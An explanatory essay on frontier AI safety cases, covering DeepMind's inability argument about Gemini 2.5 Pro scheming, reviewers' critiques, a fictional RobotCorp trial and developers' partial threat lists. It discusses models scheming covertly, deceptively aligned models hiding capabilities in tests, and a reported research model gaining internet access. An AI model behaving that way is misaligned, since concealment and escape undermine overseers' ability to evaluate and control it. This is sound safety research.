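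These arguments are alternatives. If a model cannot do something, its inclination to do it doesn't matter. Leaving an argument off the list therefore doesn't undermine the safety case, but leaving out a threat can make the top claim false. If the author relies on a single argument, however, it has to rule out the whole harm. For example, the argument that a model would not do something covers deliberate harm by the model but not mistakes.

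An author might combine several incomplete arguments, but the same problem can cause more than one of them to fail. For example, if a model is more capable than its tests suggested, it could be able to cause harm that the inability argument ruled out, and also be able to get around the safeguards.

Inability arguments also stop holding as models improve. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. A safety case for such a model can no longer rest on its inability to do this and has to rely on safeguards or alignment.

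### DeepMind's inability argument

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its top claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming when the company uses it internally. The argument has two main subclaims:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model needs both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of how people train, use and oversee it and the ability to apply that knowledge.
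- Gemini 2.5 Pro does not have both.

This step is deductive. If the harm requires two abilities and the model lacks either, the model can't cause the harm. The first subclaim serves as a side-claim because it explains why testing these two abilities is enough. Phuong and colleagues state it explicitly, which makes it easy to challenge.

Barrett, Bloomfield and four colleagues spent about one day a week for three months reviewing the case. They found little support for the first subclaim. Part of it depends on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The evidence for that claim was a short paragraph saying that oversight had stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging the company.

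The reviewers offered two counterexamples, neither of which involved covert behaviour. In 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In 2012 faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers chose their own definition, which includes losses above $1 billion from one incident. By that definition, Knight Capital's loss was not severe, but the CrowdStrike failure was, and it disproves the general claim about people under ordinary oversight. After this example, the author needs evidence about Google's own checks, although it doesn't show that they would fail in the same way.

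The reviewers judged that DeepMind's tests gave moderate support to narrow claims about how the model performed on them, but only weak support to claims about what it could do in real use. They also listed missing side-claims, undefined terms and unresolved defeaters, but they called the case unusually explicit about its structure and commended DeepMind for publishing its tests. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to make a decision or written it as research, and a research sketch doesn't need to meet the standard they applied.

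### Stages of development

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides the company's safety measures by stage. During research, OpenAI keeps models in closed test environments. When staff start using a model, the company tests its alignment and monitors it closely. After release, OpenAI tries to prevent misuse and misalignment on a large scale. The company has introduced safety cases, and it requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before release.

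Those reviews support part of the side-claim because they are meant to stop a model from entering a stage before its safeguards are ready. A model can also cross a boundary without anyone deciding to move it. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. Safeguards added only at release would not protect anyone from a research model that gets out before then.

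Coverage can differ between stages too. The risk assessments in the *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to OpenAI's released models and, "in some cases", to internal ones. Anyone who cites these assessments for a model that only staff use therefore has to check that they cover that model.

### "Clear, Compelling Arguments"

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York compare safety cases for frontier AI with those in older industries. Their main criticism, also about stages, is that AI researchers concentrate on the decision to release a finished model and say too little about how developers built it or what happens afterwards. They write that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions throughout its design, not because aircraft don't crash in tests.

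They consider this a threat to the whole idea of borrowing safety cases from other industries. AI researchers justify the method by its record in aviation, nuclear power and similar fields. If those researchers leave out the practices that produced the record, such as hazard analysis from the start of design, the record is no longer a reason to trust their safety cases.

Other criticisms concern individual steps. One published template uses test evidence to support the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel cyberattack", with no argument for why a model that fails certain tests would also fail to help with a real attack. The missing step substitutes the tests for the real world, and it needs its own side-claim.

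Feakins and colleagues also question where authors set the threshold for harm. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A badly specified goal might cause minor trouble in one setting and a disaster in another. It is therefore unclear whether such a goal belongs on a list that covers only catastrophes, and who should decide.

Feakins and colleagues present a case in GSN to show what they would prefer. Its top goal is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. They split this goal by hazardous event: CBRN capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals but has different ones. They then split the control of each event into development, deployment and post-deployment, and attach evidence from existing research.

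The example makes it easy to ask what a developer did at each stage, but it doesn't prove its top goal. Feakins and colleagues chose these two events from "many", so the list is deliberately incomplete. The events also interact. A deceptively aligned model might hide its CBRN knowledge in tests, which would weaken the evidence in the CBRN branch even if every test report were accurate.

They object to a proposal by Hilton and colleagues for a separate "pretraining safety case", because the stages of development affect one another. Their own second split, which also divides the argument by stage, has the same problem, and an author who copied it would need a side-claim about what each stage passes to the next. But their version keeps all the stages in one document, where a reviewer can compare them.

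### The model and the system around it

Most tests examine a model, but people use a system that may also include tools, long-term memory, filters and human supervisors. DeepMind's case did not specify which of these it covered. It also left "internal deployment" unclear. The term could mean use by a few research teams or by all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services such as Search and Android. The reviewers asked for a description of the system and its surroundings because a model that is harmless without tools may become harmful when it has them.

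In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli, Hawkins and colleagues argue that safety cases for both narrow AI and general-purpose models should start from the whole system (BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded). Dangerous behaviour that comes with a frontier model's wider abilities is then one part of a case about the system and the people it affects. Whoever writes the safety case still has to connect the claims about the model to the claims about the system, for example with a contract.

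### A robot company tries to reuse DeepMind's case

That join is hard to make when one company develops the model and another uses it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) includes a trial of this situation. Four people from fields including safety engineering and philosophy worked on it for 12 weeks with a team leader and the developer of the method they were testing. They played the experts who write a safety case and the managers who must decide whether to rely on it.

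Their invented company, RobotCorp, makes robots that work alongside people in places such as car factories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write the robots' software. RobotCorp already has a safety case that covers code written by people, so the team only had to address the new risks. They hoped to use DeepMind's safety case as a ready-made component, as a robot maker might use a brake supplier's test results.

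It did not fit, for three main reasons:

- DeepMind's claim covers use inside Google and takes Google's oversight for granted. RobotCorp can buy the model but not the oversight.
- The claim rules out only severe harm, which the earlier reviewers had put at more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit is $10 million, so an accident that cost $50 million would be consistent with DeepMind's claim and five times RobotCorp's limit.
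- The case had unresolved defeaters, some of which Phuong and colleagues had raised themselves.

The first problem shows that the types of argument are less separate than they look. DeepMind argues that the model would need exceptional stealth to do severe harm, but it would need such stealth only because someone is watching. Barrett and colleagues conclude that DeepMind presented a control case as an inability case. A true inability claim would hold for every customer, however closely they supervised the model.

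RobotCorp's team then wrote its own case. The top claim is that the agent has less than a one in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over the next three months. Unacceptable harm means a loss above $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products it helps to write. The team divided the permitted risk by cause:

| Cause | Permitted risk | Where the argument is |
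|---|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 | Left to a separate case on misuse |
| The agent's mistakes | 1 in 40,000 | Left to another separate case |
| The agent's scheming | 1 in 40,000 | Partly developed in the trial |

These figures add up to one in 10,000. Unlike many authors, the team also wrote down a side-claim that every harmful scenario belongs to exactly one branch, and that a scenario with several causes goes to the branch for the dominant one. They attached a defeater because nobody had tested this rule on mixed scenarios.

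The side-claim is stricter than necessary in one respect. If a scenario belongs to two branches, adding the figures counts it twice and makes the total too high, which is safe. The danger is a scenario that belongs to no branch, and the rule could create one. For example, if an employee with a grudge uses an agent that is also scheming, the rule might assign this scenario to the misuse case, whose author may have assumed that the agent is honest.

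The split between scheming and mistakes could leave another gap. The team defines scheming as covert, so an agent that openly pursued the wrong goal would not be scheming, and whether it would be making a mistake is debatable. The claim about malice leaves no such gap, because every harm either involves human malice or doesn't.

The arithmetic also contains an error one level down. The team divided scheming into harm through the robots' software and harm through RobotCorp's other systems, and noted that it had not yet split the risk between them. But the subclaim for the robots' software allows a risk of up to one in 40,000, which is the whole allowance for scheming. Any risk from the other systems could push the total over the limit, so the parent claim could be false even if both subclaims were true.

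The team itself compared its case with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations, and found risks it had omitted, such as the agent influencing staff or giving an outsider access to the company's systems. The team had left misuse to a separate case, but suspected that in a real project this might have been a mistake in choosing which risks to examine. Comparing the two hazard lists for the London warfarin service exposed gaps in the same way.

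By the end, the team had changed the decision from whether to use the agent throughout the company to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence so that a smaller group could use it later. The safety case was still incomplete, but the managers had learned from it what they would have to pay for.

### Conditions of use

Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier models supply safety cases written for use as components. Each would state the conditions under which its claims hold and what the customer must do to meet them. Other industries already do this. A part certified under IEC 61508 comes with a safety manual, and ISO 26262 requires assumptions of use for a car part developed without a specific car in mind.

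This amounts to a contract in the sense used for the warehouse robot's brake. A developer might guarantee a result for a named version of the model with certain tools and permissions, and the customer would know that the guarantee lapses if any of these change. The recommendation also covers known ways the model fails, and test results in a form customers can use in their own calculations.

The trial can't show how well this would work, because RobotCorp is fictional, the team gathered no evidence about its proposed safeguards, and DeepMind never offered its case to customers. Such documents would also be harder to write for a general-purpose model than for a brake, since customers use the model for so many purposes. But without them, each customer has to work out the model's weaknesses with less information than the developer has.

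Barrett and colleagues expect that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable models. A safety case arguing that a model is safe in any setting because it is aligned would serve customers just as well, but Barrett and colleagues know of none. Such a case would probably be hard to write, because in some experiments narrow training changed a model's behaviour elsewhere.

### Deciding with a partial list

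Developers don't claim their lists are complete. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that new and complex behaviour at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. It offers initial guidelines under three headings: technical safeguards, operational guidelines, and investigations of misalignment incidents. These are things for a developer to do, so anyone writing a safety case would still have to show that they deal with every serious threat. The guidelines do answer one of the York criticisms, because they concern training rather than release.

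Anthropic also planned a safety case that would cover only some risks. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*, the case would identify the "most immediate and relevant risks" from models that pursue misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic has since published risk reports on one threat, sabotage. The evaluator METR has reviewed at least two of them. Even a thorough report on sabotage can leave out the risk from a user who asks for help with a weapon. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that developers should publish risk reports instead of safety cases and concentrate on collecting evidence.

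There are good practical reasons to accept a partial list of threats. OpenAI wants a structured safety document before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and a team that tried to think of every threat first would never finish one. The company would still make decisions in the meantime, but with less in writing for anyone to check.

Whether a partial list of threats is enough depends on the decision. It can justify stopping a release, since one serious threat without adequate safeguards is reason enough. It may also justify a choice between two options that share the same unlisted risks. Suppose the listed threats carry a risk of three in 10,000 without a new safeguard and one in 10,000 with it. If the safeguard doesn't affect the unlisted threats, it lowers the risk by two in 10,000, however large the unlisted risks are.

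Approving a release is harder. If the company's limit is five in 10,000, the model with the safeguard meets it only if the unlisted threats together add less than four in 10,000. Work on the listed threats doesn't provide that figure, so the author has to estimate it, or the company can make a smaller decision, as RobotCorp did.

In older industries, someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk must do so explicitly. DeepMind's case doesn't meet this standard. Phuong and colleagues acknowledged several defeaters and said the case would still hold in the near future, but the reviewers found neither an estimate of the remaining risk nor a reason for accepting it.

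Outside reviewers can help if their task includes looking for what is missing. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire would work inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.
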